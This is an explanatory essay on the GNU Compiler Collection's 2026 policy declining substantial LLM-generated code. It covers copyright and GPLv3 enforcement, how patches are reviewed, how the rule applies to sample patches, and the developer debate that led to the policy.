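# Why GCC declines AI-generated code: copyright and the enforcement of GPLv3

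## Copyright, copyleft and how code enters GCC

On 29 July 2026 the steering committee of the GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), a set of free compilers, announced a policy on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text and code. Under the *AI Policy*, GCC declines "for the time being" any contribution that includes or derives from LLM output if it is large enough for copyright to matter, roughly 15 lines or more.

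The policy contains no legal argument. GCC's main licence, version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), works through copyright, and code that an LLM wrote may have no copyright owner. GPLv3 cannot protect code that nobody owns, but it is harder to determine when LLM-assisted code has no owner and how such code affects the program around it.

### What copyright covers

Copyright gives the author of an original work a set of exclusive rights over it. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL and holds the copyright in much of GCC, is based in the United States. Under US law, a work qualifies if a human author creates it independently, with a minimal degree of creativity, and records it in some lasting form, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*. Computer programs qualify, as do books and paintings. A programmer who writes a new function has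 a copyright in it as soon as they save it, although the owner of a US work must apply for registration before suing over it.

Only the copyright owner may copy the work, distribute copies, make new works based on it, or authorise others to do so. These rights last for the author's life plus seventy years, so expiry is not an issue in a dispute over a modern compiler. The owner is often not the person who wrote the code, because an employer owns what employees write as part of their jobs and an owner can transfer a copyright by contract.

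A licence is the owner's permission, with whatever terms the owner attaches. Without one, copyright makes software illegal to share, as the Free Software Foundation Europe, a sister organisation of the FSF, points out in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026). If source code is on a public website with no licence, visitors can read it but generally may not pass it on. A free software licence gives everyone permission in advance to use, study, share and change the program.

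The public domain consists of works that nobody owns. Some, including certain code, were never eligible for copyright. The copyright on others has expired, as it has for everything published in the United States before 1931. Anyone can put public-domain code in a closed product without asking. People often confuse it with free software, since anyone may copy and change either, but most free software has an owner, who has given permission and can set terms.

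Under Section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, copyright also does not protect any idea, procedure, process, system or method of operation, however the author describes it. According to the House of Representatives report on that law, copyright protects a program only to the extent that it contains the programmer's "expression of original ideas, as distinguished from the ideas themselves". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 31* lists algorithms and formulas among the exclusions.

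Copyright protects the lines of code a developer writes, but not the method they carry out. For example, when a programmer writes 60 × 60 × 24 to get the number of seconds in a day, the compiler replaces it with 86,400 so that the finished program never has to do the multiplication. Copyright doesn't cover that method, but it does cover the lines a GCC developer wrote to implement it, because the developer chose how to divide up the work, what to name things and how to arrange the checks. A competitor may learn the method and write a new version, but may not copy the lines. Methods can be protected by patents, which have their own rules. The boundary between a method and its expression is harder to find in code than in a novel, because programmers pick most of their words for what they make the machine do.

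### How copyleft uses copyright

A copyleft license lets anyone copy and change a program, provided that any version they distribute carries the same freedoms. The GNU Project developed the GPL as such a license. The project set out to build a free operating system, and GCC was that system's original compiler.

1. Copying, changing or distributing a copyrighted program generally needs the owner's permission.
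2. Through GPLv3, the owner gives that permission to everybody, on conditions. The main one is that people who distribute the program, changed or unchanged, must pass on the same freedoms and make the source code available.
3. Someone who breaks the conditions is left without permission. Their copying is then ordinary copyright infringement, and the owner can sue.

Suppose a company adds support for its own chip to GCC and sells the result without source code. It needs permission to distribute GCC at all, and GPLv3 grants that permission only if the company makes the source code available. If the company had kept its modified compiler in-house, it would have complied with the license, because GPLv3 doesn't require people to publish private changes.

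The GPL's conditions cannot apply to code that anyone may copy without copyright permission. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* defines modifying a work as copying or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* says more generally that giving up the copyright on a program "would make copyleft impossible". FSFE applies the same reasoning to uncopyrightable software, saying that nobody has the right to attach licence terms of any kind to it. Both organisations campaign for free software and have an interest in how people see the GPL, but here the wording of the licence supports them.

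The GNU Project objects to the public domain because a middleman can take the code, make a few changes and sell the result as a closed product. The buyers then lack the freedoms that the original author offered. Permissive licences deliberately allow this too; the BSD licences, for instance, require little more than credit. The GNU Project's *Why Copyleft?* uses LLVM, a compiler system that competes with GCC, as its leading example. LLVM's developers chose a non-copyleft licence, and Nvidia used LLVM to build a closed compiler for its graphics chips while keeping the chips' instruction set secret. The GNU Project considers this a serious harm, but people who prefer permissive licences would say that Nvidia did what the licence was meant to allow.

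The difference matters a lot if LLM-written code turns out to have no copyright owner. A permissive project would mainly lose the power to require credit for that code, while a copyleft project would lose the power to require that distributed modified versions of it stay under the same licence, which was the project's reason for choosing that licence.

Copyleft can also work without a lawsuit. The GNU Project describes programmers who want to contribute an improvement while their employers would rather sell it as a proprietary product. It says that employers "usually" release the code once they learn that distributing a proprietary version would be illegal, and that GCC's C++ compiler exists because of this incentive. The GNU Project gives no count of cases, so "usually" is hard to assess. The mechanism is plausible, and it depends on the employer believing that somebody could enforce the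 copyright.

### What GCC is and who runs it

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. GCC compiles C, C++, Objective-C, Fortran, Ada, Go, D, Modula-2 and COBOL. It has a separate front end for each language, but the front ends share most of the code that makes programs faster and the back ends that produce instructions for each type of processor.

That design helps explain why companies build on it. A chip maker that writes a back end for a new processor can reuse GCC's existing front ends and optimisations instead of paying for a new compiler. *GCC 16.1 Released* (Biener, 2026) mentions processors ranging from ARM, the family found in most phones, to IBM's S/390 mainframes and the Chinese LoongArch design. It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* describes GCC as central to building software for GNU and Linux systems.

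Companies can compile closed-source software with GCC, but they can't distribute a closed-source version of GCC itself. When GCC compiles a program, it may add parts of its own libraries, which could otherwise make the program subject to GPLv3's conditions. A special exception allows proprietary programs to include these parts. The camera maker Fujifilm reproduces the exception in a licence notice, Fujifilm's *libgcc v31*.

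GCC's steering committee makes the project's major decisions. By GCC's own account, developers founded the committee in 1998 to stop any person, group or organisation from taking control of the project, and in April 1999 the FSF appointed it the official GNU maintainer of GCC. Members sit as individuals and don't represent their employers. The project generally chose them to represent communities such as Fortran users or embedded-systems developers. Some do have corporate ties, though. Law (2021), in *Re: RMS removed from the GCC Steering Committee*, said three members worked for IBM or its subsidiary Red Hat.

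The committee acts only when somebody raises an issue, and voting normally lasts two weeks, according to GCC. The committee reviews nominations for maintainers, the developers responsible for particular parts of the compiler, and decides whether to accept large additions such as a new language. A new member needs the agreement of every current member and of either the head of the GNU Project or an assistant.

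How far the committee can act without the GNU Project is disputed. When it relaxed GCC's copyright rules in 2021, it described GCC as having grown into "an autonomous project". Alfred Szmidt replied on the mailing list that such a decision belonged to the head of the GNU Project and the FSF's lawyers. The AI policy came from the committee's own process. On 24 April 2026 the committee approved a GCC working group under the developer Jonathan Wakely, after contributors had begun sending in work written partly or wholly with LLMs. But the resulting policy allows for changes if the GNU Project updates its overall position.

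### The path of a patch

A patch is a proposed change to the source code. Suppose a programmer at a chip company writes a forty-line patch that helps GCC produce faster code for the company's processor. If the programmer wrote it as part of the job, the company owns the copyright under US law, so the programmer may need the company's agreement before offering the patch to anyone.

Unless a change is small, its contributor must meet GCC's legal requirements in one of two ways. The first is copyright assignment, a signed contract that transfers the copyright to the FSF. The second is the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. *Update to GCC copyright assignment policy* (Edelsohn, 2021) announced that GCC would accept the DCO, so new code can now enter GCC without the FSF becoming its owner.

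Next, the programmer tests the change. For a change to the shared parts of the compiler, they have to build all of GCC with its default languages, including a "bootstrap", in which the new compiler compiles its own source code. They then run the project's test suites and compare the results with those from before the change, to check that nothing else has broken. Where possible, the patch should include a new test.

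The programmer emails the patch to a public mailing list, explaining what it does and on which machines it has passed the tests. GCC also takes pull requests, a common way of proposing changes through a website, but its software forwards them to the same list and merges nothing automatically. A maintainer for that part of the compiler, or one of a few global reviewers who can approve changes anywhere, reads the patch and may ask for corrections. If nobody replies for about two weeks, the programmer sends a reminder. After approval, the programmer commits the patch to GCC's official source code, or asks the approver to do it if the programmer doesn't have write access.

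Much of this depends on trust. According to GCC's *Read-write Git access*, the project has no technical enforcement of its rules on who may change which part of the compiler and relies on developers to follow them. Establishing provenance, meaning where code came from and who may hold rights to it, depends on trust even more. A reviewer can test whether the forty lines work, but has little evidence of who wrote them beyond the patch itself and what the programmer says about it.

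### What an LLM does when it writes code

An LLM produces code one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Its developer trains it to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text, which usually includes a lot of public source code. When a programmer types a request, the model calculates which tokens are likely to come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Coding tools built around an LLM can also open a project's files, run the compiler and the tests, and feed any errors back to the model for another attempt.

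The chip company's programmer might instead ask an LLM to write the forty lines. They could tell it to make GCC reuse a value already loaded from memory, provided nothing has changed the value since, and get back a patch that passes every test. The programmer would have supplied only an idea, which copyright doesn't cover, while the model produced the wording and arrangement of the code, which copyright normally would. FSFE likewise says that the person behind a wholly generated work contributes "merely the idea", and finds the law in most places fairly clear that only a human can be an author.

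On that view, neither the programmer nor the company owns the forty lines, and anyone could copy them from GCC into a closed compiler without breaching GPLv3. The human-written code around them would still have its owners. But if the model reproduced somebody's existing code from its training data, the lines would have an owner, and GCC might have no permission to use them. Many real patches are less clear-cut than this one, because the programmer rewrote half of the model's output, or wrote the first version and asked the model to improve it.

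## Applying GCC's July 2026 rule to a patch

A GCC maintainer has to decide whether a patch contains or derives from LLM output, whether it is big enough to be legally significant, and whether an exception covers it. The maintainer then checks that the commit message has the right tag and that a person has signed off. The policy is a few hundred words and leaves much of this to the maintainer's judgement, as six hypothetical patches show.

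### LLM output in the patch or behind it

If a developer uses an LLM to find a bug in GCC but writes the fix by hand, the patch is acceptable at any length and needs no tag. GCC lets contributors use AI for research, analysis, debugging, patch review, and finding and reporting bugs, as long as the output stays out of the contribution. Contributors shouldn't forward an LLM's bug report word for word "without due consideration", and an LLM's review can support but not replace a human reviewer's.

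The same patch is harder to judge if the LLM proposed a fix when it reported the bug and the developer read that fix. If the developer kept the fix's structure and checks, the patch probably derives from LLM output. If they took only the idea, for example that GCC must test for overflow before a certain multiplication, it is hard to see what in the patch derives from LLM output, because copyright doesn't cover ideas and GCC permits research. GCC doesn't define "derived", and a lot of real work will fall between these two cases.

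GCC declines a 60-line change that an LLM wrote and a developer half rewrote. About thirty generated lines remain, twice the threshold, and the rewritten half started out as LLM text. Borisov, in *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code*, also reads the rule to mean that a contributor can't clean up a substantial generated implementation by hand and submit it as their own. Borisov is a journalist with no say in how GCC applies the policy, but the rule's wording supports this reading, since "derived from" would add very little if editing were enough. The rule applies whether or not the rewriting makes the developer an author under copyright law.

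That developer could start again from the bug description. The policy does not specify whether someone who has read the generated version may do this or whether someone else must.

GCC doesn't define "LLM-generated content" either. Before the policy came out, people on the mailing list asked whether the term should include auto-completion, according to GCC Newspaper's *Policy on use of LLM tools and bug fixes* (2026), a digest of the list. Some editors use a language model to finish what the programmer is typing. The policy's wording covers both accepting the end of a variable name, which is surely harmless, and accepting twenty lines with one keystroke, which looks much like asking a chatbot for them.

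The policy leaves a smaller gap on translation. In June 2026, Myers (2026) asked in *Nominations for Anthropic’s Claude for Open Source program* what a ban would mean for non-native speakers who use LLMs to translate their comments into English. The final policy exempts tools that help people work with their own computers, including screen readers, text-to-speech, direct translation, and spelling and grammar help, if the contributor verifies the output. GCC requires output from research and debugging to stay out of the patch, but it sets no such condition for translation, so a long code comment translated by an LLM is probably acceptable. A strict maintainer could still object that the exemption is about using a computer and that the comment is part of the contribution.

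### When a patch is legally significant

The usual definition of "legally significant" comes from the GNU Project's *Legally Significant Changes*, a page in its guide for maintainers. A person's contribution is legally significant if it exceeds around 15 lines of code or text, so comments and documentation count too. The guide also describes a change of "less than 15 or so" lines as not significant, which leaves the maintainer to judge a patch of exactly 15 lines. A regular series of repeated changes, such as renaming a symbol in 300 places, isn't legally significant however long it is. Ideas and bug reports don't count either.

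The GNU Project wrote this definition to help maintainers of FSF-owned packages decide when a contributor must sign copyright papers. The GNU Project's *Copyright Papers* explains that these papers give the FSF the right to distribute the code and the standing to defend its licence in court. If nobody can own generated code, then under this definition even 60 lines of it have no significance for copyright, and the rule would, oddly, never decline anything that an LLM wrote alone.

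LLM-generated code can count as legally significant under GCC's rule, because the exception for tests refers to legally significant contributions that an LLM generated "in whole or in part". A workable way to decide whether a patch is legally significant is to ask whether the same lines would need copyright papers if a person had written them.

On that reading, a newcomer's 9-line generated fix, properly tagged, is legally insignificant. Maintainers may accept it if it meets the usual patch requirements, but they may also refuse it. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (lechynte.srht.site, 2026) predicts that even a 14-line patch may be unwelcome if it reads as if a tool wrote it.

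Under the GNU guide, small changes by the same person add up, no matter when each one arrives. The manual for GNU Emacs, the GNU Project's text editor, gives three separate five-line patches as an example of reaching the limit. If one person submits three generated 8-line fixes, the first is therefore acceptable, the second brings the total to 16 lines, and the third brings it to 24, which is clearly too much.

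With ordinary code, the maintainer would now search the change log for the person's earlier patches and get papers for all of them before installing the new one. Papers can't make this fix acceptable, because GCC objects to the LLM's involvement. The maintainer would have to decline the third fix, and GCC gives no instructions about the two already installed.

It is also unclear which lines count toward the threshold. If they all do, a developer who has written 50,000 lines of GCC by hand can never submit even a two-line generated fix, though a newcomer can. Counting only generated lines seems more sensible, but a developer who contributed one a month would reach the threshold in little over a year. A third option is to judge each patch alone. The AI policy's wording allows this, since it refers to significant "contributions" and doesn't mention a person's total, but anyone could then split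 a long generated change into short patches. It's FOSS assumes that small edits add up, as they do in the GNU guide. Any project that copies GCC's rule should choose one method of counting and write it down.

### Test cases and imported code

A developer submits a 200-line test that an LLM wrote entirely. It is far over the threshold, but maintainers may accept it because GCC makes an exception for test cases. The developer still has to tag the test, understand it and answer questions about it.

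The policy gives no reason for the exception. According to the lechynte.srht.site post, the reason is that GCC can remove a bad test much more easily than bad code. This makes sense, since the compiler doesn't depend on tests to run. Developer Siddhesh Poyarekar gave a different reason in the June discussion, which Myers quotes. GCC had long taken tests from its public bug tracker "without much regard for copyright ownership questions", so he thought an exception was "probably not that big a deal".

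Poyarekar is honest about past practice but doesn't show that it was safe. If an LLM reproduces somebody's program in a test, GCC will distribute a copy of that program, just as it would if the copy were in the compiler's code. Tests are easy to remove, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. However, a company that wants to build a closed compiler gains little from copying GCC's tests, so a lack of copyright in them matters less for copyleft.

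GCC doesn't define "test case". A small program that triggers a bug clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the scripts that run thousands of such programs and compare the results also qualify, because once other developers build on them, they are no longer easy to remove.

The last of the six patches updates libsanitizer, a library for finding memory errors in running programs, which LLVM maintains and GCC copies. The policy doesn't apply to code that belongs mainly to another project and that GCC imports out of convenience or necessity, and GCC gives libsanitizer as an example. A maintainer can therefore install the update without asking how LLVM's contributors wrote it. It's FOSS reports that LLVM allows AI tools if contributors disclose them and take responsibility, so any amount of LLM-written code can enter GCC's source tree this way.

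Without this exemption, GCC would probably have to audit other projects or give up their libraries. But it's unclear whether the exemption covers a 40-line local change to libsanitizer that a GCC developer writes with an LLM, since the library belongs mainly to LLVM but the change doesn't. Somebody could also publish generated code as a separate library and then propose that GCC import it. The policy has no clause against this, though a sensible maintainer would refuse.

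### The tag and the sign-off

Every contribution that contains LLM output needs an "Assisted-by:" tag in its commit message, the note stored with a change in the project's history. This applies to both the 9-line fix and the 200-line test. GCC doesn't specify what should follow the colon.

Linux kernel developers have used the same tag since earlier in 2026 and argued about what it should contain. Their format names the model and any other analysis tools. Stoakes (2026), in *Documentation*, quotes the kernel developer David Hildenbrand, who finds it much more important to know how somebody used the LLM. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, wanted to replace the model's name with a short note such as "generate some test cases".

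A note like that would help GCC more than the name of a model. Suppose a developer sends a 50-line handwritten fix with an LLM-generated test. GCC can accept this combination, but a tag alone on the commit wouldn't show whether the LLM also wrote the fix. The developer can make this clear by explaining the tag or putting the test in its own commit.

The rule also requires that a human who understands the change submit it and be ready to answer questions, and that a human decide whether to include it. An LLM may not commit code to GCC, and only a human may add the "Signed-off-by:" line that certifies the DCO.

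A developer of the network software HAProxy, posting as wtarreau, gave a practical reason for such rules in a discussion that lechynte.srht.site summarises. Some AI-generated patches come from throwaway accounts whose owners disappear, leaving others to handle the bug reports years later. GCC's requirement covers questions during review, but it can't make contributors stay for three years, including those who write their patches by hand.

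### Undisclosed use and detection

Most of these steps depend on the contributor admitting to using an LLM. A commenter on Slashdot's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code* (2026) asked, "How do you tell?"

Readers of LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, argued over the same point in the comments on article 1086041. One commenter, alx.manpages, maintains manual pages and has enforced a no-AI rule. This maintainer finds AI use easy to spot in non-trivial patches from people who don't contribute regularly, because the patches contain basic mistakes two lines away from a perfect version of the same thing, and nearly always a line that "screams 'AI'". The contributors admitted using AI when confronted, and some rewrote their patches by hand while others left.

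The systemd developer bluca took the opposite view, writing that when a competent programmer uses a recent model, "the result is simply indistinguishable" from other code. The systemd project, whose software starts and manages services on many Linux systems, used to require a label on AI-assisted patches but dropped the requirement as pointless.

The manual-page maintainer and bluca could both be right, because the maintainer was talking about occasional contributors and bluca about skilled programmers using good models. The confessions are decent evidence that the maintainer's suspicions were often correct, although the summary gives no numbers. They aren't evidence about patches that never looked suspicious. The lechynte.srht.site post calls this survivorship bias, because reviewers who "can always tell" only learn about the bad cases. Better models will presumably make more AI-generated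 patches hard to recognize, so GCC can't rely on reviewers spotting them to enforce the rule.

The kernel's experience also suggests that contributors under-report AI use. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes a proposal by developer Sasha Levin to abolish the kernel's tag. About 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh test version, carried the tag. Developers believe actual use is much wider, though the report gives no measured figure. Many contributors don't know about the requirement, and some deliberately ignore it.

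The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code, so contributors there risk little by disclosing that they used AI. GCC declines long patches that contributors disclose as AI-generated, so its contributors are probably more tempted not to disclose AI use.

The main objection from quotemstr, a commenter on the LWN article, was that "Unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty." A developer who told the maintainer that a 60-line patch was generated would be refused, while one who submitted the same patch without saying so could pass review and get credit for the fix. Maintainers would reject incompetent patches even without the rule. The policy mostly affects what the lechynte.srht.site post calls "the honest middle".

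Another commenter, dskoll, replied that people who break rules eventually slip up, because they have to keep answering questions about code they didn't write, possibly for years, in a community where reputation matters. This is a good argument about contributors who have a reputation to lose, but it is weaker for a skilled programmer who understands the generated code well enough to answer any question about it.

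The rule may also help GCC when reviewers can't detect AI-generated code. Another Slashdot commenter thought such policies exist mainly to shift liability for copied code to the person who submitted it. If copied code were found, GCC could show that it had forbidden the contribution and replace the code. It is uncertain whether this would protect the project in court, and the commenter expected GCC would have to stop distributing the code in any case.

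GCC has set no penalty for breaking the rule. It asks people to assume good faith and to guide contributors who haven't followed the policy yet, which makes it a little easier to admit a violation. But a GCC maintainer may not be able to let contributors rewrite their patches by hand, as the manual-page maintainer could, because the new version could still derive from the old one.

### Earlier commits and later uses of the tag

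GCC already contained LLM-assisted code when the policy came out. In June 2026 the contributor Christopher Albert listed commits in GCC's main branch and noted that all of them had involved some help from LLMs. GCC Newspaper reports that Albert also published the repository behind this workflow. "Some help" could mean debugging, which GCC still allows, or writing most of a patch.

The policy has no clause on code that GCC has already accepted, so these commits can stay, and nobody has to tag or rewrite them. GCC can find them using Albert's list. If other people used LLMs without a tag or a list, GCC has no similar way to find their code.

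The word "derived" is again hard to apply when the generated code is older. If a developer fixes a bug by hand in a function that an LLM wrote in May, the new version derives from LLM output. Read literally, the policy would stop GCC from making any substantial repair to that function short of replacing it. Maintainers are unlikely to apply it that way. More realistically, if the GNU guide's method of counting ignores timing, generated lines from before July 2026 count toward a contributor's 15-line allowance.

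For newer code, a developer can search for the tag to list the tagged commits. Git, the system that stores GCC's source code, records which commit last changed each line, so the developer can also see which lines from those commits remain. If a change in the law or the GNU Project's position made generated code unacceptable, GCC could rewrite the tagged fixes and delete the tagged tests.

The record could also help with copyright registration. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes U.S. Copyright Office guidance that applicants who include AI-generated text in a larger work should claim only the parts that people wrote. A list of tagged commits is a reasonable starting point for identifying those parts. LPAR also argues that nobody could enforce the GPL on Linux without tags, but the quoted guidance doesn't support nearly so strong a claim.

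GCC puts the disclosure in the commit message, which keeps it in the code's permanent history. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported in October that the Linux kernel was dropping its AI tag, although Linuxiac noted a day later that the change was still a proposal. According to an LWN report quoted by LPAR, kernel maintainers still want to know how people made their patches, but they want this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers would see it there, but it wouldn't be in the code's permanent history.

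A tag can also help measure AI use. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test version of Linux. *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the kernel's tag could show whether he was right. But many people leave the tag out, so counting tagged patches could have given only a minimum for AI use.

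If everyone obeys the policy, the tagged commits will contain short fixes and tests, the least worrying kinds of generated code. A more serious gap in GCC's record is that a long generated patch somebody slipped past review would have no tag, so GCC can't treat untagged code as human-written.

GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027. It has no expiry date, so the rule stays in force unless GCC changes it. GCC could decide on its own what "derived" means, which lines count towards the 15, and what contributors should write in the tag, but the review can't settle who owns LLM output.

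## The reasons GCC developers gave

GCC gives no reason on its policy page for declining LLM-generated code, related to GPLv3 or otherwise. It only notes that people have "strongly held and widely varying opinions" about LLMs. The reasons on record come mostly from emails that individual developers wrote in the spring of 2026, before the rule existed.

Maintainers considering the same rule need to know which of these reasons they share. Those worried only about poor quality, for example, could review patches more strictly and leave copyright out of their policy.

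### From a bug report to a draft policy

In December 2025 a user attached an LLM-written patch to a GCC bug report. The patch was meant to fix a regression in GCC 16, something that had worked in an earlier version but no longer did. GCC had no rule on whether maintainers could accept such a patch. The discussion turned to binutils, the GNU Project's tools for assembling and linking programs, whose policy on LLM contributions GCC might use as a model.

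On 14 March 2026 a contributor called Jerry D asked on GCC's main mailing list whether a policy existed yet. Jerry D wrote that LLM services seemed to be getting very good at fixing bugs, though they sometimes added lines unrelated to the fix. Jeffrey Law replied in one sentence that the steering committee was trying to work out a good policy, but gave no reasons.

A month later, on 16 April, Richard Earnshaw noted that the Linux kernel had recently adopted a policy and asked what progress GCC had made towards one. Jonathan Wakely answered that he and Carlos O'Donell had drafted a policy, that the steering committee was also looking into the issue, and that the FSF was working on policies too.

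The draft's rules on sign-off and attribution resembled the kernel's. An LLM couldn't sign off a patch, and contributors should credit it with "Assisted-by" instead of "Co-authored-by". But the draft ruled out generated code, which the kernel accepts. Developers could still use AI for assistance, ideas and testing.

Wakely said that the legal status of AI-generated code was unclear, that the code was not copyrightable, and that it did not meet the legal prerequisites for contributing to GCC.

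Those claims are slightly inconsistent, because if the law is unclear, it is too early to say that nobody can own the code. Wakely may have meant that wholly generated code has no owner, while the status of mixed code is uncertain. FSFE described the law in roughly those terms four months later. The point about prerequisites is clearest for copyright assignment, because a contributor who owns no copyright in a patch has nothing to transfer to the FSF. It is less clear for contributors who use the DCO, because they certify that they have the right to submit the code but don't transfer any copyright.

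### Albert's reply and the question of copied code

Christopher Albert, whose LLM-assisted commits were already in GCC, objected on 17 April. He had developed a substantial part of his recent GCC work with AI tools, which in at least some cases had done more than supply ideas. But he had reviewed, tested and signed off every patch himself, and he took full responsibility for every line. He doubted that he could have fixed so many bugs at that quality and speed without the tools. He warned that a strict rule could make GCC give up a way of working that had gone well and fall behind more pragmatic projects.

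This is decent evidence that a careful contributor can produce useful patches with an LLM, since GCC's maintainers had accepted them. But it is one person's account of his own work, and a maintainer's approval doesn't determine who owns the code.

Albert argued that Wakely had drawn the legal line in the wrong place. He cited the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI, European case law and a British statute, and concluded that what mattered was whether a person had enough authorship and control over the final result. None of these sources, in his view, supported a simple rule of "assistance allowed, generation forbidden".

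Albert then proposed that the deciding question for GCC should instead be whether the contributor takes full responsibility through careful review, any necessary rewriting, testing and sign-off. But taking responsibility for code does not make someone its author, just as an editor can check and answer for every sentence of a book without having written any. Of these steps, only rewriting would clearly put human expression into the code.

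His legal test also faces a practical objection that Wakely didn't raise. If ownership depends on how much control a person had, somebody has to assess that control for each patch. FSFE cites the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, as saying that some project leaders refuse all AI-generated contributions to spare maintainers this kind of analysis. A flat rule will turn away some code that does have a human author, but it takes much less work to apply.

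Wakely replied with a second concern, asking how Albert could know that the LLM hadn't reproduced another project's code almost word for word. Someone who uses an LLM has to trust the model on this, unlike someone who typed the code and knows they didn't copy it. He wrote that the output might therefore be an unlicensed copy of code that somebody already owned, in addition to the problem that nobody could copyright it.

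Albert thought the risk was real but manageable. By signing off, a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code, whether they typed, pasted or generated it, and takes on the legal burden. He also expected that, for code as specialised as GCC's, a model would mostly reproduce GCC itself or other free compilers. He thought the only ones of these whose licences conflicted with GCC's were those under version 2 of the GPL alone, such as the old Open64 compiler. If copied code did get into GCC, the developers could add an attribution or rewrite it.

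Wakely still objected, writing that anyone who asserts that generated code isn't copied from training data "is making a claim they can't back up". Albert said that he was willing to take the risk as the person signing. Wakely replied, "That doesn't mean the project has to be willing to take it."

Wakely had the stronger argument here. A sign-off identifies who is responsible for the code, but the contributor still doesn't know where the lines came from, and GCC distributes them. Albert's guess about what a model would copy is plausible for code that only a compiler needs, but less convincing for sorting, hashing or parsing code, which all kinds of programs contain. The two also disagreed about how often models copy, which is an empirical question.

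Neither of them argued that generated code would make GPLv3 harder to enforce. The GPL came up only in Albert's remark about Open64, where the issue was whether two licences are compatible.

### Trust, quality and other objections

Richard Biener agreed with Albert "to some extent", but he wanted the patches tagged and worried about newcomers, because GCC can't easily trust somebody without a track record to follow a vague rule in the right spirit. He also worried that LLMs are "so convincing in their hallucinations" that code might get worse in the large areas of the compiler that few people know well. He conceded that this was really a problem with unmaintained code, whoever contributes to it.

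That is a better argument than a general complaint about bad AI code, because it explains why reviewers might miss the mistakes. But it supports a narrower rule than the one GCC adopted. GCC now declines sixty generated lines from a veteran developer working on a well-maintained part of the compiler, where Biener's worry hardly applies.

According to GCC Newspaper, Biener also suggested that LLMs could finish conversions of old code that developers had left incomplete, but weren't ready to implement new compiler features. Eric Botcazou agreed and wanted to limit LLMs to changes with a local scope. Giacomo Tesio mentioned a company policy of including the prompts in any commit that contained LLM output, to help reviewers. GCC Newspaper also reports that other participants raised maintainability, ecological and geopolitical concerns, but doesn't explain the last two.

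In his reply to Biener, Albert admitted that he hadn't publicly disclosed his use of AI because he was afraid GCC would reject the patches. He had been more open in private, and promised to tag his patches from then on. Andrea Pinski responded that GCC should have rejected the earlier patches, and should now reject them for the lack of disclosure as well, so Albert's fear seems to have been reasonable.

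Pinski pointed to OpenJDK, the free version of Java, which rejects LLM-based patches over security and intellectual property. Pinski also objected that LLMs are closed off to many people, harm the environment, and mix unknown inputs into code that may not be legal to use. Only the last objection is about copyright, and it repeats Wakely's worry about copying.

### The assessment GCC promised

The steering committee approved Wakely's working group on 24 April, one week after this exchange. O'Donell, Sudakshina Das and Jason Merrill volunteered. According to a Russian news report on the policy, *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями* (unclestephen, 2026), Joel Sherrill, Sam James, Robin Dapp and Arthur Cohen also took part.

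On its planning page, GCC called the assessment and justification "as important as the policy itself" and promised a detailed assessment with outside references. At the end of May, that section of the page still contained only a "TODO". The policy GCC published two months later includes no assessment, and no finished version has been found.

The group had also kept open the option of releasing a simple policy first while another group drafted a detailed one. The July policy is a few hundred words long and has a planned review, so it looks a lot like the simple version.

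In June, O'Donell offered to put a ban on LLM contributions in place until the group had a first draft. The message from Myers shows that Siddhesh Poyarekar supported the idea and preferred something like the binutils policy. Neither gave a reason for the ban in that exchange, and copyright came up only in Poyarekar's remark about GCC's tests.

The discussion had begun with nominations for a programme for open-source developers run by Anthropic, which sells LLMs. O'Donell said he would ask the working group whether it thought he could be impartial about AI policy. On 20 June, he reported that it had decided he could.

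### What the FSF and Richard Stallman said

The FSF had already raised the legal questions with GCC developers. Krzysztof Siewicz, its licensing and compliance manager, led an hour-long session on 28 September 2025 at the GNU Tools Cauldron, a conference for people who work on GCC and related tools (GNU Tools Cauldron, *Krzysztof Siewicz*, 2025). The session's abstract listed LLM-generated contributions to GNU as one topic, along with attribution notices and GPL compliance (GNU Tools Cauldron, 2025).

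According to FAUN.dev's session summary, *FSF Talks GPL Compliance and AI Code at GNU Cauldron*, Siewicz asked whether copyright protects LLM-generated code and whether that code could infringe existing copyrights. He wanted clear guidelines for contributors. He also thought many of the problems were familiar, because programmers have long pasted in code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

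LWN covered the session in *The FSF considers large language models*. *FSF Examines Licensing Implications of Large Language Models for Free Software*, a summary by birdculture, adds that the FSF was concerned about whether generated code is a derivative work of the training data. If it is, the training data's licences could apply to the output.

Wakely raised much the same two concerns seven months later, though there is no evidence that he got them from Siewicz. Both accounts of the session are second-hand. In them Siewicz, a lawyer, asks questions but does not recommend a ban or argue that generated code would weaken GPLv3.

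The GNU Project was slow to set a policy on LLM-generated code. According to a mailing-list reply from around March 2026, which mistermodal reposted in *What is the policy/attitude towards LLM contributions in GNU Emacs?*, Emacs was waiting for a policy covering all GNU packages and refusing LLM-generated code in the meantime "as a precaution". That same month, Siewicz wrote an FSF statement on a copyright case against Anthropic, urging companies that train LLMs on huge downloads from the internet to give users those models "in freedom". The statement, which Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* reproduces in part, concerns the data used to train LLMs and doesn't help maintainers decide whether to accept LLM-generated code.

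Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU Project and wrote the original GCC, also sent an email about AI policies for GNU projects. The working group discussed it at a meeting in May, according to GCC Newspaper's *AI Policy Working Group Met* (2026). The digest doesn't report what Stallman wrote, so it is unclear whether the email affected the policy.

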